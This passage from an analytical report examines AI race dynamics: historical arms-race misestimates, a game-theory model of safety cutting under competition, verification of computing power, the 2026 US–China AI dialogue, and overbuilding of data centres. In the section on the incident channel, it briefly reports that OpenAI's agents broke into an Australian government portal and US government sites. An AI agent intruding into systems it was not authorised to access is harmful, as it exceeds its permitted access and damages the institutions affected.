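| Soviet intercontinental missiles (US intelligence, 1958) | 1960 | 100 | A handful |
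| Soviet intercontinental missiles (US intelligence, 1958) | 1961, or 1962 at the latest | 500 | About 10 in 1961, a few dozen in 1962 |

The dreadnought was a new type of battleship that made older ones nearly obsolete. In the winter of 1908–09, the British Admiralty learned that German yards were stockpiling materials and that Germany had promised contracts for some ships before its parliament voted the money. The reports were partly true, but the early contracts did not produce ships any sooner. Germany had 13 dreadnoughts by the end of 1912, about what its published programme implied.

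A dreadnought took more than two years to build, so Britain had to decide in 1909 what it would need in 1912. The Admiralty asked for six new ships, and ministers who wanted to save money, including David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, offered four. After a public campaign, the government ordered eight. Churchill later acknowledged that Germany had built no secret dreadnoughts. The extra ships were still useful when war came in 1914, so ordering more than a threat requires is not always wasteful.

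The missile gap began after the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. The American estimate of August 1958 concerned what Soviet industry could produce, but politicians and journalists often read it as a forecast of what Soviet leaders would choose to produce. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. Satellite photographs filled in much of the rest, and in September 1961 US intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

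By then Kennedy had already speeded up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes, and the build-up continued after the correction. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, explained why in a 1967 speech. He said the United States had had no evidence that the Soviet Union planned to use its full capacity, but a planner had to prepare for "the worst plausible case". He added that with more accurate information the country would not have needed such a large arsenal.

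The strategist Albert Wohlstetter replied to this account in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He compared the forecasts that American defence secretaries published during the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed. Most forecasts of missile numbers were too low, even at the high end of their range. This is strong evidence against the idea that Americans always exaggerated the threat, but the 1958 forecasts had been too high, so American forecasters erred in both directions within about ten years.

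Wohlstetter's forecasts date from a period when the United States could count Soviet silos fairly well by satellite. Better photographs had shortened the detection lag, but they did not show how many silos Soviet leaders would decide to add. Part of the later growth may also have been a delayed response to the American build-up, which a forecaster who treated Soviet plans as fixed would have missed.

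A rival's AI is harder to count than its bombers or missiles. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, but the images don't show which model is being trained there or how good it will be. Estimates of a rival's AI could easily be too high for a few years and then too low.

### When better information makes a race riskier

In the naval and missile cases, better information would have led countries to build less. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) describes a race in which better information increases the danger.

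In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e measures enmity, and at e = 1 a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than reducing safety does.

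With two teams, the equilibrium depends on what they know:

- If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose s = μ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1.
- If each knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + e), again up to 1.
- If both capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, up to 1.

The last rule shows why information about a rival can make disaster more likely. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety until the rival no longer gains by undercutting it, while a leader that knows it is far enough ahead can be completely safe. On average, the added risk in close races outweighs the reduced risk when the lead is large. The disaster probabilities below are this report's own calculations from these rules.

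| What the teams know | e = 1, μ = 1 | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that more teams and more information both raise the risk. With two teams, the risk is lowest when neither knows any team's capabilities, including its own. But the last column shows that once teams know their own capabilities, learning each other's can lower the risk. Real governments and labs know a good deal about themselves, so the second and third rows are the relevant ones to compare. Whether the risk rises or falls between them depends on e and μ.

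Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study the same question for states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Their conclusion is also conditional, since revealing capabilities does not always make a race safer. Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe the paper as analysing how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety.

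The models of hidden capabilities in the previous section support the opposite conclusion, because in them a shorter lag makes an agreement to pace easier to keep. They differ from *Racing to the Precipice* mainly in what a player can do with the information. In that paper, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot make promises or respond to broken ones, so it can use news of a close rival only to cut corners. In the other models, firms can respond when they see a rival racing.

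Measuring a rival's capability shows how close the race is, which may frighten the leader. Evidence that the rival is keeping to an agreed pace reassures the leader without revealing this. Governments that want to slow down together would therefore do better to verify each other's pace than to publish a ranking of their capabilities.

Disclosing the research itself could also slow the race, according to a model of competing labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). In its illustrative calibration, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top experts in every field. A common rule on research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from an assumed 75 percent to about 4 percent. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the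 labs would slow to the same pace without a rule.

Gan concedes that in practice labs publish late and keep some research private, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals. The last point is probably decisive between countries, because a government that restricts chip exports to preserve a lead is unlikely to let its labs publish research that would give that lead away. Gan also finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all labs, because its rivals slow down only partially.

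### Verifying computing power

Compute is the easiest part of AI for one state to monitor in another, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a handful of companies make nearly all of them, and the data centres that hold them use a lot of power. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check how these chips are used. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights it was processing. Labs would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips to see whether the snapshots matched the records. States would also have to track chip sales to keep anyone from building a secret cluster.

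Inspectors can sample the chips on a register instead of checking every one. If 1 percent of the chips took part in a forbidden run, and their snapshots revealed it, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time, however large the register. But sampling cannot find chips that are missing from the register. Smuggled chips are one such problem, and chips that China makes for itself may become a larger one. Bessent described a "paucity" of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence. From each licensed sale, Washington learns how many chips were sold and who bought them. As Chinese labs move to domestic chips, the United States loses that information.

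The Commerce Department's November 2026 restrictions also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. They may slow Chinese labs but could also push work to places where American suppliers cannot see it. Limiting compute does not limit progress from better algorithms. DeepSeek's V3 is the standard example of a lab getting more from the same chips.

Some proposals rely on threats rather than inspections. Fudenberg and Koh cite Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) and the AI Futures Project (2026), who outline how the United States and China might sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. Such a threat requires even better information than a treaty does, because a state that planned against the high end of its estimate, as the United States did in 1961, could attack a data centre to stop a race that was not happening.

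### The US–China dialogue since September 2026

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to make the dialogue permanent and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

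The U.S. and China used different names for their talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) used the White House's name, while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called them a dialogue on artificial intelligence. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which otherwise match closely. Both statements describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions limits on development or any way to check them.

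An incident channel shortens the delay in learning about accidents. If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid, a quick message could keep the victim from treating it as a deliberate attack. The channel would not show how capable a rival's AI is or how fast it is advancing. It also works only if a government knows what its own labs' systems have done and is willing to admit it. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* notes that OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government portal and several US government sites. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, nearly two months after the agreement, the two sides had yet to settle the channel's details.

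On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could reduce the error in each side's estimates, provided that both ran them on their best models, including unreleased ones. Bessent said the presidents instead agreed at Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Verifying the agreement would be harder than counting chips, because the same weapon can fire with or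 without a person's approval.

At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent argued that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes an analyst, George Chen, who thought progress would be easier on farm trade than on AI and chip controls.

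The second US-China dialogue on AI was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Neither government seems to have published an outcome. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had led the first dialogue, and officials were preparing the second within the same trade talks, so a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt it. At the start of December, China's Commerce Ministry complained about American rules on chips and remote computing and about sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups, as Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reports. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their tariff truce was set to expire on 10 January 2027.

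## Data-centre orders that take years to arrive

A lab that learned today of a rival's larger training run could not match it for a year or more, because it would first have to find chips and a powered building for them. This commitment lag is usually the longest delay a lab faces. It matters most when a lab ignores the compute it has already ordered, because late self-correction alone can destabilise a race.

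### From empty land to a training run

The campus that the developer Crusoe built for Oracle and OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, illustrates the timing. The energy company Lancium picked the site in 2021 for bitcoin mining. Crusoe started on the first two buildings in June 2024. Oracle began delivering racks of Nvidia chips a year later, and by July 2025 OpenAI was running early training jobs on them. Crusoe started six more buildings in March 2025, which would bring the campus to 1.2 gigawatts (a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor), and planned to have power in them by mid-2026.

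The length of the lag depends on which step it is measured from. OpenAI waited about a year from ground-breaking to its first training jobs, but more than three years passed between Lancium's choice of the site and the first racks. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) write that buying land and delivering a data centre on it can take more than four years. Epoch AI, which tracks large sites through permits and satellite images, found in late 2025 that some gigawatt-scale projects were aiming for two years or less from ground-breaking. A lab that rents a prepared site therefore has a much shorter lag than one that starts with undeveloped land.

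Power equipment has some of the longest queues. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie surveyed transformer lead times in mid-2025, and GE Vernova, a large American maker of gas turbines, tells investors how far ahead customers have booked its factories. Dominion Energy, the utility for northern Virginia's data-centre cluster, has told developers its waiting times for large connections. For chips, Asianet Newsable's *More Pain For NVDA?* reports supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo's estimates of how far ahead customers have ordered.

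| Step | Lead time | Basis | Can overlap with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection for a large site | Up to 7 years in the worst-served areas | Dominion Energy, 2024 | Permits, equipment orders |
| Large transformers | About 2.5 years | Wood Mackenzie, mid-2025 | Permits, construction |
| Large gas turbines | 3 years or more for a new order | GE Vernova, end of 2025 | Permits, construction |
| First building, ground-breaking to power | About a year at a fast site | Abilene | Chip production |
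| Chips | Orders reach 1 to 3 years ahead | Kuo, late 2026 | Everything above |
| First training jobs after racks arrive | Weeks | Abilene | Work on later buildings |

These steps would take more than a decade if done one after another. Developers finish in a few years because they order transformers and turbines before they have permits, and chips before they have a building to put them in. The opening date then depends on whichever item is ready last, so finishing the building sooner doesn't help a site that is still waiting for a substation. xAI says it got its first Memphis cluster running in 122 days. It avoided constructing a building by moving into an empty factory, and avoided much of the wait for a grid connection by bringing in mobile gas turbines.

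Overlapping the steps is risky because the buyer has to commit money to later ones while earlier ones can still fail. A rack of chips that arrives before the power supply is ready sits idle and loses value. Memory and networking parts have their own queues. Micron has already contracted more than 75 percent of its deliveries for fiscal 2027, according to Fakti.bg, and Coherent, which makes optical parts for data centres, has filled nearly all its 2027 capacity and is taking reservations for 2028.

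### What the buyers have signed

The largest buyers disclose how much they have promised to pay for equipment, power and buildings not yet delivered. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) compares the filings of Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Amazon for the quarter ending 30 September 2026.

| Company | Purchase commitments | Part due soon | Leases signed but not yet started | What the company counts |
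|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $924.4bn | $213.4bn within 12 months | $130.5bn | Includes open purchase orders; uses the contract maximum where price or volume can vary |
| Meta | $454.5bn | $167.3bn by the end of 2027 | $355.7bn | Only contracts it cannot cancel; uses the minimum where terms vary |
| Amazon | $159.6bn | $77.9bn by the end of 2027 | $164.9bn | Property and equipment only; leaves out orders it can generally cancel; uses the minimum where prices vary |

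The figures in the commitments column are not comparable, so adding them up would be a mistake. Alphabet's total is nearly six times Amazon's partly because Alphabet reports the maximum it might pay, while Amazon reports the minimum. Amazon reports a further $94.8 billion for energy, digital content and software. Microsoft publishes no total, but it warns investors that it may have to sign long-term commitments to get scarce supplies.

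Of Alphabet's total, $802.1 billion is for contracts with more than a year left to run. Some of these contracts reserve suppliers' production capacity as far ahead as 2032. *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion* (Chang, 2026) gave the company's total at the end of June as $811 billion. If Alphabet counted the same things both times, the total grew by about 14 percent in three months. Alphabet owes the money only if its suppliers deliver.

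Alphabet also backs other companies' orders. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports $98.5 billion of guarantees in the same filing, covering other firms' data centres and power equipment. In the filing reproduced in edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies*, Alphabet put its maximum exposure at the end of 2025 at $5.7 billion, for guarantees that helped power suppliers buy equipment with long lead times. If Alphabet promises to cover the bill, a power company can order a turbine before it has a customer. The two figures cover different things, so the growth between them is hard to measure.

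The filings also give a rough measure of the last part of the lag. Alphabet held $145.3 billion of assets that it had paid for or accrued but not yet put to use, mostly technical infrastructure under construction or assembly. That is more than its capital spending for the previous nine months ($132.0 billion). If most of the spending passes through this stage, roughly nine months pass between spending money on equipment or construction and putting the result to use, on top of the years spent in queues.

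### Who can cancel, and when

Most energy contracts in Alphabet's filing are take-or-pay, so the buyer pays for a minimum amount whether or not it uses it, and they carry substantial fees for leaving early. The contracts run for three to 26 years. Long leases have a similar effect, since a tenant pays rent even on an empty building. A company that overestimated demand would therefore keep receiving and paying for much of what it had ordered.

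Late delivery is the usual ground for leaving a data-centre contract. Anthropic can leave its $45 billion agreement with Nscale, a London company building a large site in West Virginia, if Nscale misses its deadlines for financing or delivery, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays*, which draws on reporting by the Financial Times. Such clauses let a customer wait for a late site if demand is strong, or leave the developer with a half-finished project if demand has weakened.

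Customers and developers often renegotiate instead. TeraWulf and Cipher, two former bitcoin miners, are building sites for Anthropic through the cloud company Fluidstack. Both recently got slightly more time in revised leases, partly because Anthropic and Fluidstack had changed the designs. In return, Cipher agreed to pay the first $359 million of any cost overrun on a Texas project.

Under one arrangement, Meta may owe up to $14.7 billion for cloud capacity over five years, but the amount falls if the provider sells the capacity to somebody else. This helps Meta while other customers are short of compute. In a general glut, when Meta would most want to leave, the provider would struggle to find another buyer.

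### Delayed, blocked and doubtful projects

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported on shortages of electrical equipment, using data from the research firm Sightline Climate. Sightline found that only about 5 of the roughly 12 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity expected in 2026 were under construction. Other outlets turned this into a widely circulated claim that half of the year's data centres faced delay or cancellation. Tangermann's *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* stated it as fact, referring to "roughly half the data centers slated to open".

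Knuhtsen and colleagues objected in June that the comparison was wrong on both sides. By their count, the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts for themselves. Much of the capacity counted as late never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026, because the developers had no finance, no grid studies and no equipment on order. One Texas project, announced in June 2025 for early 2026, was still looking for a developer and a customer. Over the previous six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast for the large cloud companies' self-built capacity at the end of 2026 by about 1 percent.

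SemiAnalysis sells that forecast, so it has a commercial reason to ridicule competitors, and an unchanged forecast can still be wrong. But later evidence fits its main objection. Hindustan Times reported in the autumn that Bernstein analysts judged only about 35 percent of the planned American pipeline credible. If that is right, most announced projects will fail or shrink, and counting each failure as lost capacity overstates the damage. RegLayer, a regulatory intelligence company, counted at least 47 large projects that were delayed, withdrawn or refused during 2026, but that count is a better measure of local opposition than of lost compute.

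The developer of Nebius's New Jersey site planned to deliver the first 50-megawatt phase in four months, but SemiAnalysis estimates that it took ten or eleven. The shell went up quickly, but suppliers were late and the cooling and electrical work took far longer. Nebius had expected 100 megawatts by the end of 2025 but had about 25 running in mid-December.

Oracle told investors in June 2026 that it would deliver its New Mexico campus, part of OpenAI's Stargate programme, in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect delivery in 2029. The site was to generate its own power with gas turbines, but Oracle switched to fuel cells after problems with the turbines' air-quality permits. The fuel cells also need gas, and the only pipeline planned for the site had lost its route across state land and then its fast federal approval. The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure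 gives it an edge over Anthropic* reports that OpenAI also paused its British project, blaming regulation and energy costs.

Established buyers may do better than newcomers. When Alphabet raised its 2026 capital budget in July, its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said that suppliers had delivered capacity faster than expected, according to Investor.bg's *Целта на Alphabet за разходи за 205 млрд. долара подхрани опасенията*. In the race model, the commitment lag is therefore a range, and a delayed project can arrive two years after its neighbour. A buyer who cannot tell which projects will slip has a reason to order more than it needs.

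### Ordering the same shortfall twice

Suppose a firm has 100 units of compute and its customers want 100. Demand then jumps to 140. New capacity takes two years to arrive. Once a year, the firm compares its capacity with demand and orders the difference.

In the year of the jump, the firm sees a shortfall of 40 and orders 40. A year later nothing has arrived, so it still sees a shortfall of 40 and orders another 40. The following year the first order arrives, capacity reaches 140 and the firm stops ordering. The second 40 arrive a year after that.

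| Year | Two-year delivery, ignoring orders in progress | Three-year delivery, ignoring orders in progress | Two-year delivery, counting orders in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 140 | 100 | 140 |
| 3 | 180 | 140 | 140 |
| 4 | 180 | 180 | 140 |
| 5 | 180 | 220 | 140 |

With a three-year delay, the firm places three orders before the first data centre opens, and capacity reaches 220. A firm that counts the capacity it has already ordered places one order and stops at 140, however long delivery takes. The overshoot comes from both the delay and the ordering rule. The example has no rival, so none of the overshoot comes from racing.

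Reviewing more often makes the mistake worse. If the firm reviewed every quarter and ordered the whole visible shortfall each time, it would place eight orders in two years and end up with 420 units. Ordering only 25% of the shortfall each quarter overshoots much less, but capacity still peaks at 195 units.

How much the excess matters depends on future demand. If demand starts growing at 40 percent a year from 140, it reaches 180 in about nine months, and the firm has only built too early. With the larger excess, demand would take about sixteen months to grow from 140 to 220. If demand stays flat, the extra chips sit idle until they are obsolete.

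### Ordering for a market that keeps growing

Steady growth hides this mistake. Suppose demand grows by 40 percent every year, delivery takes two years, and the firm keeps ordering the gap between demand and installed capacity, ignoring what is already on order. Once the pattern settles, capacity is about 64 percent of demand. The firm is short every year, and each shortage seems to confirm that it was right to order. Now suppose growth stops when demand is 100. The firm has 64 units and another 62 on the way, and it orders 10 more before all of those arrive. Three years after growth stopped, it has 136. A shortage of compute today is therefore weak evidence that the firm hasn't already ordered too much.

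A firm in this market has to forecast demand as well as count its pipeline, because if it orders only up to today's demand, it will be two years behind when the capacity opens. At 40 percent growth a year, it should order enough to have 196 units in two years for every 100 that customers want now. If growth stops the day after it orders, it will own almost twice what it needs, a larger excess than the careless firm's.

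Amodei's fear of bankruptcy comes from the same problem, with faster growth. If demand grows tenfold a year, a firm that orders the right amount of compute a year too early has ten times what its customers need, and one that orders it a year late has a tenth of what it could have sold.

Leaders of other companies have weighed these errors differently. Altman wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI was more likely to have too little compute than too much, and that too little was the more serious risk. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was a greater risk for Meta. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, made the same judgment in 2024. Much of the difference may be because Alphabet and Meta can pay for a mistake out of advertising profits, while Anthropic cannot.

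In an April 2026 memo to investors, OpenAI claimed that its early building had already paid off. According to Tangermann, it planned to grow from 1.9 gigawatts of compute in 2025 to 30 by 2030, and expected Anthropic to grow from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to seven or eight by the end of 2027. The two forecasts are for dates three years apart. OpenAI would have to grow by about 74 percent a year to reach its target, and at that steady rate it would have less than six gigawatts at the end of 2027. The published figures therefore do not show that OpenAI is pulling ahead, although it may be planning to build faster in the early years. OpenAI had also cut its planned spending through 2030 by more than half, to about $600 billion. Labs evidently do revise these programmes before the capacity arrives, at least the parts they have announced but not signed.

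### Do people really ignore what is on order?

The best-known evidence comes from a board game. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1989), teams of four ran a beer supply chain, with one player each as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Players saw only the orders from the next stage down. An order took about four weeks to arrive, holding a case cost 50 cents a week, and an unfilled order cost a dollar a week. Customers bought four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

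That single step set off large swings. On average, factory orders peaked at 32 cases a week, and teams spent about ten times as much as they would have under a simple benchmark rule. Afterwards, most players blamed the customers, whose demand they believed had risen and fallen. Sterman fitted an ordering rule to the choices of 44 players and estimated that they counted only about a third of the beer already on its way. In the compute example, a firm that counted a third of its pipeline would build up to about 167 units.

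Sterman's players did not know what customers would do. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told players the range of demand and how likely each level was, but those players still gave too little weight to orders they had placed and not yet received. A stronger objection to applying these results to Alphabet is that the players were students playing for small stakes, whereas Alphabet has accountants to list its outstanding orders every quarter and is unlikely to overlook $924 billion of commitments.

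It may well misjudge its competitors' commitments, though, and there is evidence of this from shipping. Owners of dry bulk ships, which carry cargoes such as ore, coal and grain, wait between one and a half and three years for a new vessel. Greenwood and Hanson (2015), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, used data beginning in 1976 and found that when ships were earning a lot, owners paid more for used ships and ordered more new ones, and the returns that followed were low. They attribute this to owners expecting high demand to last longer than it does and underestimating how many ships their competitors will order in response. In their estimates, modest mistakes of this kind produce very large swings in prices and investment.

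Suppliers can make the second mistake even if they correctly account for what they have already ordered. Suppose demand for compute rises by 40 units, and each of four suppliers expects to win half of it. Each orders 20 units, so 80 arrive.

A boom in dry-bulk shipping ended in 2008. The Baltic Dry Index, which tracks the cost of hiring dry-bulk ships, fell from nearly 11,800 in May to below 700 in December. Shipyards went on delivering vessels ordered during the boom for years afterwards.

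Kalouptsidi (2014), in *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping*, studied the same industry, using the prices of second-hand ships to infer what owners thought a ship would earn over its life. She compared investment with no delay, with a fixed delay, and with the real pattern, in which shipyard queues lengthen during booms. Removing the delays made investment higher and more volatile, which runs against the simple story that delays add to volatility. Owners who can get a ship at once respond to every rise in demand, whereas a long queue discourages some from ordering.

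The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Kalouptsidi assumes that owners form correct expectations, so her results show how delay affects people who forecast well. Greenwood and Hanson allow owners to make mistakes, which can then accumulate during the delay before anyone sees the result. The queues for turbines and transformers may therefore be reducing AI investment and making it steadier, provided that buyers are taking one another's orders into account.

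### Why forward-looking firms may not overshoot

Economists studied a version of this problem long before data centres. In the cobweb model, farmers decide how much to plant based on last season's price. After a poor harvest the price is high, so they plant too much. The price then collapses, and they plant too little. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, pointed out that farmers who behaved this way would make the same predictable error every year, and that anyone who noticed could profit from it. If farmers instead expected the price the market would produce given how much everyone was planting, the regular swings would disappear.

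Farmers in Muth's model still make mistakes, because the weather surprises them, but they don't make mistakes they could have foreseen when they planted. The theories can therefore be told apart by checking whether excess capacity follows predictably from high spending, which would count against Muth. Greenwood and Hanson found this pattern in shipping. An excess of data centres would not be enough to refute Muth, because demand might have disappointed for reasons nobody could have known. AI has had only one investment boom, so nobody can yet run the same test on data centres.

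Long lead times can even make it sensible to build early. *Investment Lags* (Bar-Ilan and Strange, 1996) starts from the standard advice that a firm in an uncertain market should wait and learn more before spending money it cannot recover. A firm loses little by waiting if it can build instantly once the news is good, but with a long construction delay it misses good years while it builds. If it can also abandon a project that turns out badly, its losses from starting early are limited.

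Construction delays can make it better for a lab to start a data centre before it knows whether demand will be high. Suppose a lab can pay 20 today for land and a place in the grid queue, and will learn in a year whether demand is high, with even odds. If it is, the finished data centre is worth 100 after the remaining costs. If not, the lab abandons the project. Starting now is worth half of 100, minus 20, or 30. If the lab could build instantly, waiting would be worth half of 80, or 40, because the lab would pay the 20 only if demand were high. But if waiting means opening a year late and losing 40 of the 100, it is worth only half of 40, or 20.

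Alphabet's guarantees for power equipment look like this kind of early, limited payment. The argument weakens once a firm signs take-or-pay contracts, because the firm can no longer withdraw cheaply. The argument also implies that sensible planning will normally leave many sites with land and a grid application but no building. Counts of abandoned projects will include some that developers were always prepared to drop.

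### Double ordering

A buyer that expects suppliers to ration their output has a reason to order more than it wants, as Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) describe in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*. If a chipmaker can fill only half of its orders and shares out chips in proportion to order size, a customer that needs 100 should order 200. Other customers do the same, so the chipmaker overestimates demand and may expand to meet it. When supply recovers, the customers cancel the extra orders. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, had taken many such orders by the end of the dot-com boom, and in 2001 it wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory.

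Unreliable projects also encourage labs to order more than they need. If a lab needs 40 more units and expects only 35 percent of projects to be finished, it has to order about 114. If every project were finished, its capacity would rise from 100 to 214 instead of 140.

Speculative ordering is clearest in requests for electricity. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing more than 410 gigawatts of requests from large users, with data centres accounting for over 87 percent, although the state's record peak demand is about 85 gigawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 gigawatts of data-centre demand there as phantom. Speculative filings began to slow after Texas required applicants to show that they controlled a site and to pay at least $100,000 for a study. Because that fee is small next to the cost of a data centre, the slowdown suggests that many requests were not backed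 by serious plans.

In November 2026 Altman warned that several chipmakers were negotiating component deliveries on the assumption that the same few customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, would each buy huge volumes from them, Fakti.bg reports. Their plans do not allow for how fast data centres can open. He said that supply was still short of demand and expected demand to keep growing over the long term. Altman is an unusually good source on the chipmakers' assumptions because he knows what OpenAI has told each of its suppliers.

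OpenAI's reported chip purchases may add up to more computing capacity than it planned. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in August that OpenAI had committed to 12 gigawatts of computing infrastructure by 2030. In October 2025 OpenAI had also announced plans for 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips and 10 gigawatts of chips designed with Broadcom. If the 12 gigawatts are all Nvidia's, that makes 28 gigawatts, close to the 30 that OpenAI planned in total. Kuo now estimates that OpenAI will seek about 12 million of Google's TPU chips across 2028 and 2029. At roughly a kilowatt each, those would need another 12 gigawatts, bringing the total to about 40. Unless OpenAI has raised its planned total since April or dropped some of the earlier plans, the figures for the four suppliers cannot all be right.

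The same estimates imply that Google would depend heavily on two customers. Kuo expects Anthropic to seek about 14 million TPUs over the same two years, which brings the two labs' total to 26 million. He forecasts total shipments of 30 to 33 million, which would leave only 4 to 7 million for Google's own use and all other customers. Either Google will ship more than he forecasts or the labs will get fewer TPUs than they ask for, and if they expect a shortfall, they have a reason to ask for more.

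Firm contracts discourage double ordering because customers must pay for every chip they order. Cisco's customers could cancel with little penalty, but Alphabet's energy suppliers have made sure that Alphabet cannot. The same terms also stop buyers from correcting honest mistakes. Suppliers that relax them get more phantom orders, while those that insist on them pass the risk to customers. Some of those customers, like the labs, could not pay if their own revenue fell short.

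## Whether AI spending has already overshot

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent $207 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which takes these figures from the Financial Times, reports that most of the money went on chips and data centres. Some of this spending may be overshoot caused by delay, and some may be over-investment that rivalry would cause even without delay. Or customers may want everything the companies are building.

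### Overbuilding with no delay

Suppose four companies sell AI services, and each company's share of total revenue equals its share of total compute. A unit of compute costs 1. Total revenue is 20 times the square root of total compute, so 100 units earn 200 and 400 units earn 400.

If the companies could agree on a total, they would build 100 units, 25 each, and make a joint profit of 100. One more unit would then add 1 to industry revenue, which only covers its cost. But the company that built it would gain 1.75 in revenue, because 0.75 would come from the other three. The companies therefore keep building until they reach about 306 units, where revenue is 350 and the joint profit is only 44. This happens even though no company misjudges anything, no order arrives late, and every chip is in use.

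Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, calls this kind of situation a strategic trap, because investing heavily is the best choice for any large firm whatever its rivals do. Goswami also argues that investment running far ahead of revenue is neither unusual nor necessarily disastrous.

The excess is smaller when extra compute brings in more new business. If revenue grew with the 0.8 power of compute, the companies would build 2.4 times as much as they would choose together, instead of 3.1 times. The excess is larger when customers favour the company with the most compute. In the original example, if a company with 10 percent more compute than a rival earned 11 percent more revenue, the total would rise to 361 units and the joint profit would fall to 19.

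Whether 306 units is too many depends on whose gains count. Customers usually get more out of a service than they pay for it. With that benefit included in the example, the best total for everyone is 400 units, so the rivals build too little. Rivalry causes over-investment for society as a whole only if an extra unit takes more from rivals than it gives to users.

### The BIS estimate

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, estimates the excess by modelling the boom as a contest over time between firms that expect a few winners to take most of the market. Using data from company accounts and disclosed deals, it puts AI investment at about 1.5 times the socially efficient level in a baseline it calls conservative. The ratio is about three where demand is less elastic, meaning that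 it responds less to lower prices. The four-company example moves in the same direction, because weak demand leaves a firm with little to gain except its rivals' customers.

The four companies expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026. Applying the BIS ratios to that spending, which is a crude use of them, gives an excess of about $240 billion in the baseline and nearly $490 billion in the less elastic case. The range is wide mostly because future demand for AI is so uncertain.

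In the BIS model, firms also hurry because having capacity ready first gives them a head start. They commit money before they know how productive the technology will be, which makes a bust more likely. This money is hard to recover, unlike an early payment for land and a place in the grid queue.

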